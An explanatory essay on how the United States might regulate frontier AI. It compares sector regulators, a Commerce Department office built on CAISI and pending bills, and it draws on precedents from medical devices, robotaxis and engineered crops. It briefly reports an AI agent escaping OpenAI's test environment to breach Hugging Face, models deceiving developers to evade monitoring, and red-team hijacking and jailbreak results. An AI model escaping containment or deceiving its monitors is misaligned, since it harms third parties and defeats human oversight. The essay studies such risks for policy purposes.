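# Who should regulate frontier AI, and how a regulator should weigh its risks against its benefits

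## What has to be decided: the agency, its powers and its test

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People use them as chatbots and increasingly as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The abilities that make such a model useful to a biologist or a software engineer could also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's network. Developers also cannot yet guarantee that a model will follow its instructions. Much of the argument in Washington is now about who should regulate these models, and how.

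A statute needs a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable", and legislators have usually based it on the amount of computing used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, is typical. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later substantial modification. A frontier developer is any company that has trained such a model or started to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that an earlier federal draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify "large" developers. A well-funded start-up that had trained a frontier model but had no sales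 would therefore be a frontier developer under the state laws but exempt under that federal draft.

The amount of computing used in training is a convenient measure because a company knows the figure before training begins. But it is an imperfect proxy for capability, because as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match last year's model above it. The alternative is to define which models are covered by what they can do, as President Trump did in June 2026 with an executive order covering models that pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. That is closer to the actual worry, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it.

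Frontier models fit badly into the US regulatory system, which is divided mostly by product and industry. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, the banking agencies oversee lenders, and the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft. One frontier model can summarise a patient's notes, help to assess a loan, write software for a power company and analyse intelligence for an army. The FDA can judge a diagnostic tool that runs on the model, but nobody there is responsible for checking whether the same model would help a criminal attack a bank.

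Some harms also arise before a product exists. In July 2026 an AI agent broke out of OpenAI's test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Commentators on Lawfare, a legal and national-security site, traced the attack to a combination of OpenAI models, one of which the company had not yet released. A regulator whose authority starts when a product reaches customers would have had no authority over that unreleased model. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from the Office of Rep. Trahan, allows for this by defining catastrophic risk to cover a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment.

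### Three decisions

People who call for "an FDA for AI" are usually answering three questions at once: which body regulates, what it may do, and what test it uses to make decisions. It helps to separate these questions, because people can agree on one and still disagree widely on the others.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were in front of Congress at the start of December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act and two newer texts, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. But MONITOR would require developers to get approval for every release of an advanced model, while under SAFE the government would set safety standards and test models itself. FRONTIER would not create binding federal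 safety standards.

The test can vary even within one bill. In the July version of FRONTIER, private auditors would judge whether a developer has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it. The Secretary of Commerce, deciding whether to halt a model, would ask whether it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, without weighing its benefits.

The three decisions constrain one another in practice. An agency cannot run an approval system without people who can test models. If the test requires weighing a model's risks against its benefits, the agency needs to understand both, and one that knows a great deal about cyberattacks may know very little about a model's value to medicine.

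### The powers, from weakest to strongest

Regulators' powers form a rough ladder.

1. Require disclosure: under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.
2. Demand information: under the same bill, developers would have to tell a Commerce Department official about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model.
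3. Inspect and test: under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally.
4. Order corrections: the Federal Aviation Administration can oblige aircraft owners to fix a known defect before they fly again.
5. Approve before release: under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator agreed.
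6. Stop a model: under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

The last two rungs, approval and the power to stop a model, are closer than their order suggests, and in one respect approval is the heavier power. An approval rule blocks a release until the agency acts, whereas a power to stop lets a model go ahead unless an official intervenes and justifies the interruption. In the Office of Rep. Trahan's summary, a provisional stop order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding, and the Secretary carries the burden of proof at any hearing. This difference probably explains why stopping powers have attracted legislators who would not vote for licensing. Members of the House proposed such a power within days of the Hugging Face breach, as Baeza Garcia (2026)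 reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

Stopping powers are worth little on their own, though, because an official who receives no incident reports and cannot test anything will not know when to use them.

One proposal, the SAFE AI Act, fits awkwardly on the ladder. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret these powers as broad enough to ban fully automated AI research. Such orders would control how a company conducts its research, which most product regulators never do.

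CAISI today has none of the six powers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Zoë Baird, until recently a senior counsellor to the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the institute, pointed out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) that the institute builds consensus standards and does not regulate. CAISI can test a model only if the developer lets it.

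### Where an agency gets its authority

A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Normally, Congress first passes a statute that names the agency, sets its task and provides penalties. The agency then fills in the detail by rulemaking. It publishes a draft rule, invites public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule with the force of law. A company that objects can sue, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency has gone beyond its statute, skipped a required step or failed to give sensible reasons.

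All this takes time, which is awkward for a technology that changes every few months. The July FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to make its first rules. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues considered the act's biggest problem.

Two lines of Supreme Court decisions make it risky for an agency to rely on an existing statute for the power it needs, even if doing so might be faster.

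The first is *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended *Chevron* deference, the forty-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still give weight to an agency's expertise, and they must respect a choice that Congress has lawfully left to the agency. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright* describes the result as a massive transfer of power to the courts. But the group's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, which examines the first 14 months of decisions, notes an emerging consensus that the ruling has changed judges' rhetoric more than the outcomes of cases. That finding is more believable because the group favours strong regulation and dislikes the ruling. It should still reassure an AI regulator only a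 little, because a regulator relying on an old statute would be claiming a newer and larger power than most agencies do.

The second is the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court held that an agency claiming power over a question of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of a vague provision. The Environmental Protection Agency lost because it had read a little-used part of the Clean Air Act as permission to move electricity generation away from coal.

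Suppose the Federal Trade Commission announced that its old power over unfair and deceptive business practices allowed it to license frontier models. A court would interpret the statute without deferring to the commission, and would then ask whether Congress had clearly given the commission control of one of the largest industries in the country. The commission would very likely lose. If it instead sued a developer for lying to customers about safety tests, as it has sued other companies for deception for decades, neither doctrine would be much of an obstacle. Old statutes can support action against particular products and conduct, but they are a weak basis for requiring approval before release.

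A new statute would solve most of this, since Congress can write the authorisation as clearly as it likes. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would remain a hard case. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. Nobody yet knows whether the courts will also treat a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) advises Congress to build speech protections into any licensing system, whatever the courts decide.

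### What a president can do alone

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can set priorities, assign work to departments, invite companies to cooperate and use any power that an existing statute gives the president. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on models above the 10²⁶ line. An order cannot create a licence requirement that no statute supports, spend money that Congress has not provided or bind the next president. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. An order also cannot cancel state laws by itself, and a blog essay in the Harvard Law Review describes how the Trump administration has instead pressed courts and agencies to block them.

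Despite these limits, the executive branch can put pressure on a company it wants something from. The June 2026 order, number 14409, set up a voluntary review and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Within two weeks the government had placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, a step that *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) discussed as unprecedented. In October Emil Michael, a senior defence official on the president's AI task force, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. A company that has heard this threat may feel less free to decline a voluntary review. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system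 and said outsiders could not tell which models it covered because the administration had not published its framework.

The complaint is partly about procedure. Heath (2026) argued in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Officials who work this way can move much faster than an agency acting under a statute, but companies and the public lose the published test, the chance to comment and much of their ability to challenge a decision in court.

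### The position in December 2026

No federal statute creates a regulator for frontier AI. Federal review of new models remains formally voluntary, although *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Ropes & Gray, notes how much institutional machinery supports it. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, by Duball, described it as self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. These pledges are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, Stan (2026) reported on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. California, New York and Illinois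 have passed their own frontier-safety laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will have the three bills to consider, though President Trump can veto whatever passes. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written by Londono (2026) for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees that veto as an opening for light-touch legislation.

### Five answers to the first decision

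Most proposals for who should regulate frontier AI in the United States adopt one of five positions or combine several. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, combines the second with part of the fifth.

1. The regulators that already oversee medicine, finance, transport and other sectors should each handle AI in their own field, where they understand the harms.
2. An office in the Commerce Department should regulate frontier models, building on the testing that CAISI already does.
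3. The national-security agencies should do it, because the gravest dangers are cyberattacks and weapons, and these agencies hold the secrets needed to judge them.
4. Congress should create a new independent agency with no other job and some distance from the White House.
5. The industry should pay for a body that writes and enforces standards, and private auditors should inspect the developers, with a public agency supervising both.

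## The case for the regulators that already oversee each sector

People who want to leave AI to existing regulators argue that a language model causes harm only when a business such as a hospital, a lender or a carmaker uses it, and that the agencies overseeing those businesses already know what tends to go wrong there. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has been drafting federal AI legislation, gave the standard example at a policy summit in Washington. He said a model might be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker and "completely benign" in a video game, MeriTalk reported. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, likens treating all AI alike to putting power stations and toasters under one rulebook.

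Supporters add that the law already covers most of what people fear. The Cato Institute wrote in March 2026 that "there's no AI exception to existing law", so fraud is still illegal when a chatbot writes the letter. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise argues that statutes that don't mention technology still apply to AI. It also warns that rules written for AI this early will probably prohibit useful things while missing the harmful ones. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations leads with a practical argument, that agencies can use the powers they have today without waiting for a divided Congress.

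This has been the Trump administration's stated policy. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advised that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. In January, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House subcommittee that sector-specific AI rules might be necessary, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In June, responding to a draft bill from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Cato Institute (2026) again urged Congress to check what existing rules cover and then respond narrowly to particular applications. Londono, also of Cato, defines the light touch as "avoiding rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology".

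If existing regulators oversee AI, how strictly it is regulated will depend on the sector, because the regulators' powers differ so much. The same model could need government approval in a medical scanner but not in a car.

### Medical devices: approval, with later changes agreed in advance

The FDA reviews most medical devices that pose any real risk before they go on sale, including software that reads scans or detects an abnormal heart rhythm. Makers usually use the 510(k) process, in which they show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through De Novo review, and the riskiest need full premarket approval. Obernolte said the agency had issued "thousands" of permits for AI in devices. The FDA's public list held only about 1,250 in July 2025, but that is still more experience of approving AI products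 than any other US regulator has.

Device law developed around products that stay the same after approval, whereas AI developers want to retrain their models. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan. According to its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker should describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then carry out the listed changes without a new submission. Ropes & Gray (2024) thought this particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve.

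Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans and expects to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. Its plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable detection rate. The company can ship the retrained model if it passes, but has to go back to the FDA if it wants the software to find tumours as well.

This is the sector approach at its best. An expert agency found a way to supervise a changing model without reviewing every version, and needed only a short amendment from Congress in 2022 to give the method a firm legal basis. But the method works because everyone knows what the stroke detector is for and what counts as an error. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer often cannot predict which abilities the next round of training will add.

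The FDA's authority also depends on a product's intended use. Software offered for diagnosing disease is normally a medical device, but a general chatbot that millions of people consult about their symptoms may not be. When a device company rents its model from OpenAI or Google, the FDA deals with the device company, which may have little say in how the model changes.

### Cars: self-certification and recall

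The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards but does not approve vehicles in advance. The law requires each manufacturer to certify that its own vehicles meet the standards, as NHTSA (2020) restated in a Federal Register notice. If a defect appears later, the agency can investigate and require a recall. Investigations generally take 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving.

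Tesla's Cybercab shows how much this leaves to the manufacturer. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, while many of the federal standards assume a human driver who uses them. Tesla could have asked for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, but instead certified that the Cybercab complied with every applicable standard. It began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day to examine the data behind the certification, including how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

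Recalls of automated cars can be fast. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi drove slowly into floodwater on a 40 mph road. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, and four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo owned all the cars, so nobody had to bring one to a garage.

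A quick recall may not fix the problem. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA began to question whether the remedy had worked, as Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for having the new software fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, although Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Waymo's cars have had similar trouble on freeways. In June NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,871 systems that might drive into closed construction zones. In November Waymo issued two more recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes, days after California barred its cars from freeways, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall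 days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

The Congressional Research Service cites industry reviews that found self-driving cars had 85% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over roughly 7 million miles. The figure deserves some caution because the cars drove only in limited areas and researchers have not agreed on how to measure their safety. Even so, a rule requiring proof of safety first might have kept a useful technology off the road for years.

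The approach suits cars because mistakes usually happen one at a time and in public, and because Waymo can change its whole fleet in an afternoon. But a frontier developer cannot recall a model whose weights people have downloaded, and a single failure could do far more damage than one car in a flood.

NHTSA's experience also weakens the argument from speed. The agency could investigate robotaxis at once, but it still lacks standards designed for them. Congress has passed none of the bills on the subject introduced since 2017. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the current proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require makers to write a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) and let regulators see it. Smart Cities Dive reported that makers could certify these safety cases themselves under the January draft. Brooks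 (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected that the draft would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

### What the Federal Trade Commission can reach

For products with no specialist regulator, supporters of the sector approach can point to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose authority covers most of the economy. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC therefore already has a rough way to weigh an AI product's harms against its benefits.

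The commission has mostly used its power to police deception. Sayyed (2026), commenting for the think tank TechFreedom, lists four actions over claims about AI, against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer". Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the commission alleged that it was 53% accurate on general text.

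The same reasoning could apply to a frontier developer that lies about its safety tests, which makes voluntary safety promises partly enforceable. But the commission has much less basis for a case against a developer that says nothing about safety. Its unfairness power does not depend on a promise, but it would have to show that injury to consumers had happened or was likely, which is hard for a rare catastrophe. The commission also generally cannot impose civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5, so the deterrent is weak for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

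A power this general can also be used for purposes other than safety. In July 2026, after an order from President Trump, the FTC (2026) proposed to treat an AI company as potentially deceptive if it distorts its system's answers for undisclosed ideological ends. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) objected that the proposal went beyond Section 5 and violated the First Amendment.

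### The closest precedent: engineered plants and animals

The United States has divided a new general-purpose technology among existing agencies before. By the mid-1980s, companies could move genes between organisms and wanted to sell the resulting products. The Reagan administration decided that existing laws were largely sufficient, and in June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulated plants that might harm other plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated pesticides (including those that plants make in their own tissues) and some microbes. The FDA regulated food and drugs. A maize plant engineered to kill insects could therefore involve the USDA for its effect on agriculture, the EPA for the insecticide and the FDA for the safety of the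 food.

The framework was based on the idea that government should regulate products, not the processes used to make them. A herbicide-tolerant grass may spread as a weed whether a breeder produced it by crossing plants or a laboratory inserted a gene, so a regulator should ask what the grass does and where people will plant it. Advocates of sector regulation make much the same argument about AI when they say regulators should evaluate a pacemaker that uses AI and ignore how its model was trained.

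The framework succeeded in one major respect. Engineered varieties came to occupy more than 90% of US maize, soybean and cotton acreage, and the National Academies found in 2016 no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe than conventional foods. Problems arose with products that the old statutes did not fit.

The AquAdvantage salmon is the best-known example. Its developer, AquaBounty, gave Atlantic salmon a growth-hormone gene from Chinook salmon and a genetic switch from another fish, the ocean pout, so that they grew to market size in roughly half the usual time. No statute dealt with engineered animals, but federal law defines a drug to include an article intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. The FDA reasoned that the inserted DNA fit this definition, so it reviewed the DNA as a new animal drug.

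AquaBounty began the process in 1995, won approval in November 2015 and gave up fish farming in 2024. The legal category explains only part of the twenty years it took to win approval. The FDA did not publish its guidance on engineered animals until 2009, and by 2010 its staff had concluded that the salmon was safe to eat. Environmental review and political opposition took up much of the rest. But the category did give a drug regulator the awkward task of assessing what would happen if the fish escaped and reached wild populations. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the FDA had not examined this adequately, though he left the approval in place.

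The old statutes left a gap for engineered plants. USDA's authority came from laws against plant pests, so its 1987 rules covered an engineered plant if the developer had used a pest to make it. Most developers had, because the usual way to insert a gene was with a soil bacterium that causes plant disease. In 2011 Scotts Miracle-Gro showed USDA a herbicide-tolerant bluegrass that it had made without a pest, by firing DNA into cells on tiny metal particles. USDA agreed that its rules did not apply, so regulation depended on how a plant was made, even though the policy was meant to ignore the process. There was reason for concern about such grasses, because a herbicide-tolerant bentgrass from an earlier Scotts project had spread beyond its Oregon test fields in 2003.

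USDA tried to fix this in 2020 with a rule that paid more attention to a plant's traits and exempted many changes that conventional breeding could also produce. In December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down, finding that the department had not properly justified its choices. USDA went back to the older rules, so how a gene was inserted could again decide whether a plant needed review.

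Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call this kind of problem "regulatory debt." They compare laws stretched to fit new technology with the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline. Each is reasonable at the time but makes later work that builds on it harder. Their examples come from technology policy, but biotechnology fits the description well, because existing law let the industry start quickly and caused problems later.

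### Harms that belong to no sector

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a hard case for the sector approach, because it involved no medical device or vehicle and one of the models was not yet on sale. The FTC could ask whether OpenAI had misled customers about its precautions, but that is not the main issue. Criminal law on hacking mainly targets people who intend to break in, so it is poorly suited to cases where a program breaks in against its developer's wishes.

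Sector agencies can help defend against cyberattacks, mostly by making potential targets more secure. The FDA requires makers of connected devices to plan for security flaws, bank examiners check banks' defences, and energy regulators enforce security standards for the electricity grid. This work is worth doing whoever regulates AI. But it means protecting many thousands of potential targets one by one, while the new capability comes from a handful of developers that none of these agencies supervises.

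The biotechnology premise of "product, not process" supports the case for sector regulators less than it first appears to. A model's skill at finding software flaws is a property of the product, just as a plant's resistance to herbicide is, so the premise gives no reason to leave the model itself unexamined. Applied strictly, it does count against legal thresholds based on training computation, because they describe how a developer made a model.

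Many advocates of the sector approach now accept some special treatment for frontier models. Thierer (2025), in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, told Congress that generally applicable laws can deal with harmful uses, but he wanted CAISI and its parent institute to oversee the safety of frontier models. The White House framework opposed a new rulemaking body but asked Congress to make sure that national-security agencies could understand frontier models. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, relies on existing sector law by default and considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low. He would still require developers to monitor for unauthorised activity by their agents and report serious incidents involving internal models. The disagreement is now more about how small the exception for frontier models can be than about whether to make one.

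### A small central unit

Obernolte would keep the sector regulators in charge and give them technical help. CAISI would build what he calls a "regulatory toolbox" of tests and standards, and each agency would apply it in its own field. This would spare the FDA, NHTSA and the banking agencies from each having to work out how to test the same underlying model. But an agency can apply these tests and standards only where it has authority, and no sector agency had authority over the model that attacked Hugging Face.

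Frazier (2026), writing for Cato in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, concedes that existing institutions are "poorly equipped to evaluate" the cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks of frontier models. He proposes that Congress charter several private evaluation bodies, each under an existing agency. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would keep these bodies informed, decide which models are capable enough to fall under the system, and set a minimum standard of testing. Public agencies would either keep the power to suspend a model or at least have to review any suspension before it took effect.

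The plan's advantage is that people who know biology would handle biological questions. It is weak on loss of control, meaning a model that escapes or resists its developer's supervision. Frazier counts this among the real dangers, but no existing department specializes in it. The cybersecurity agency mostly advises companies and has few powers to compel them, so Congress would have to give it new powers.

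CAISI's role would also grow. It would make the most important rules in the system by deciding which frontier models fall under the law and how thoroughly evaluators must test them. To do this, it would need legal authority, money and staff who can test the models themselves.

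## The case for an office in the Commerce Department

Obernolte and Frazier would leave most AI to existing regulators, but both rely on CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, for the technical work. Other members of Congress want the department to do the regulating too, and Obernolte agrees when it comes to frontier models. Some would give CAISI legal powers, and others would create a new office in the department.

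### What CAISI does now

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. No statute establishes CAISI, so it has little legal protection if a later secretary wants to shrink or close it.

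CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to let CAISI look for security risks in their models before release, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

These agreements have produced useful results. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The flaws looked harmless because OpenAI had other protections, but CAISI's testers got past those by combining the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI also tests foreign models that anyone can download. That month it found that a DeepSeek model complied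 with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, against 8% for comparable American models.

CAISI does this on a small budget, with Congress giving it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers developers that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, a thousand times CAISI's maximum for the year.

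### The vote to put CAISI into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill by Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for that meeting, would keep the center inside NIST and authorise $20 million a year. The center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil-service pay scale, at salaries as high as the vice president's. Its director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The law would expire after five years.

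Obernolte called his own bill's funding "insufficient". He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and to remove the cap on experts, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers, Roll Call reported.

The bill would make CAISI permanent enough to plan ahead, but not a regulator. Evaluations would still depend on voluntary agreements, and the director would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". No federal, state or local government could use what developers disclose to the center to regulate the related activity, even if a company reported that its own tests had shown a model giving useful help with a nerve agent. That protection gives companies good reason to be candid, but it would be very strange for a regulator to accept such a limit.

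### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

Four weeks after the vote, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which does create a regulator. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they circulated in June. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

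- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to, must publish a report with each new model that covers its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any risk assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must register, publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has. Every three months it must also send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.
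- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It must retain an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by Commerce, to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

Franklin, one of the Republican sponsors, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would confine its rules to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. But its revenue tests may make the rules too narrow. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, where it would not have to publish a framework or have an auditor.

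The computing threshold has a similar problem. The bill directs Commerce officials to set it so that it captures the models that present catastrophic risk, but lets them raise it by regulation and not lower it. As training methods improve, they are more likely to need to lower it than to raise it.

The reporting duty is stronger. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve no actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring. The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted as a loss of control, so OpenAI would have had three days to report it. The June draft allowed 15 days for an incident report, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

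The bill is weaker on what happens after an auditor finds a problem. A very large developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the auditor's recommendations, and the auditor then has a week to say whether that is adequate. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an auditor or refusing it access, but none for declining its recommendations. If the danger is imminent, the auditor must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. If a weakness is serious but not yet an emergency, Commerce can order another assessment but not a repair.

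An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run all this, with what the Office of Rep. Trahan calls "narrow" rulemaking authority. The bill creates the position in one line of its definitions. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill provides no appropriation or special hiring power and never mentions CAISI. The June draft had given most of the same duties to CAISI's director and authorised $100 million a year. The new under secretary would have to find staff, set up an office and write three sets of rules within 180 days.

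The Secretary alone would appoint this under secretary, while the president nominates and the Senate confirms all the others in the department. The Constitution allows Congress to let department heads appoint lower-ranking officers. But senators would not question the country's main AI regulator before the appointment, and the regulator would owe the job entirely to the Secretary.

### The November revisions and the rival texts

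Pressure to strengthen the bill grew over the summer. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was seeking a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan published a revised version on 19 November.

It replaces the under secretary with an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. An assistant secretary ranks lower, but would have a proper office and would have answered senators' questions in public. The government would assign evaluators to developers, whereas in the July version each developer chose and paid its auditor, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds before 2008. The office could also order a developer to correct a problem, backed by civil penalties, which fills the gap between giving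 advice and ordering an emergency stop.

The revised bill also calls for reports of near misses. For example, an agent might find a way out of its test environment, and an engineer might notice before the agent reaches the internet. Nothing would have been stolen or damaged, and the company might honestly say that it never lost control. But a regulator that received ten such reports from four companies would learn that a common type of test environment was unsafe, and could warn other companies.

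The outline of the SAFE AI Act, published the same day, also places the regulator in Commerce but gives the powers described earlier to CAISI itself. Trahan's office could order a company to repair a particular fault, while CAISI under SAFE could tell a company how to run its research and would need to know much more about that research to use that power well.

In 2024 Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have put CAISI's predecessor into law at NIST to develop voluntary standards. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June House draft took its text on CAISI from a 2026 version of that bill. This October Cantwell published a framework for frontier AI, and Londono (2026) responded in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier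 AI* that a federal framework would help only if it displaced state law.

Cantwell also wrote to the administration with the Republican Mike Rounds, urging it to mandate safety standards and independent testing. The two senators wanted federal agencies to test more rigorously for security threats and for models' ability to escape a test environment, according to Johnson (2026) in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. This goes well beyond the voluntary approach Cantwell took in 2024. But companies could still refuse a test until Congress acted.

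### Why Commerce appeals to so many legislators

Commerce already has staff who have tested frontier models. The ChatGPT Agent case required expertise in both ordinary software security and the ways AI agents in particular fail, and few public bodies have both. CAISI's staff also know whom to call at each company and how to handle an unreleased model without leaking it. A new agency would need its first year or two to build the same expertise and contacts, and models now improve noticeably in a few months.

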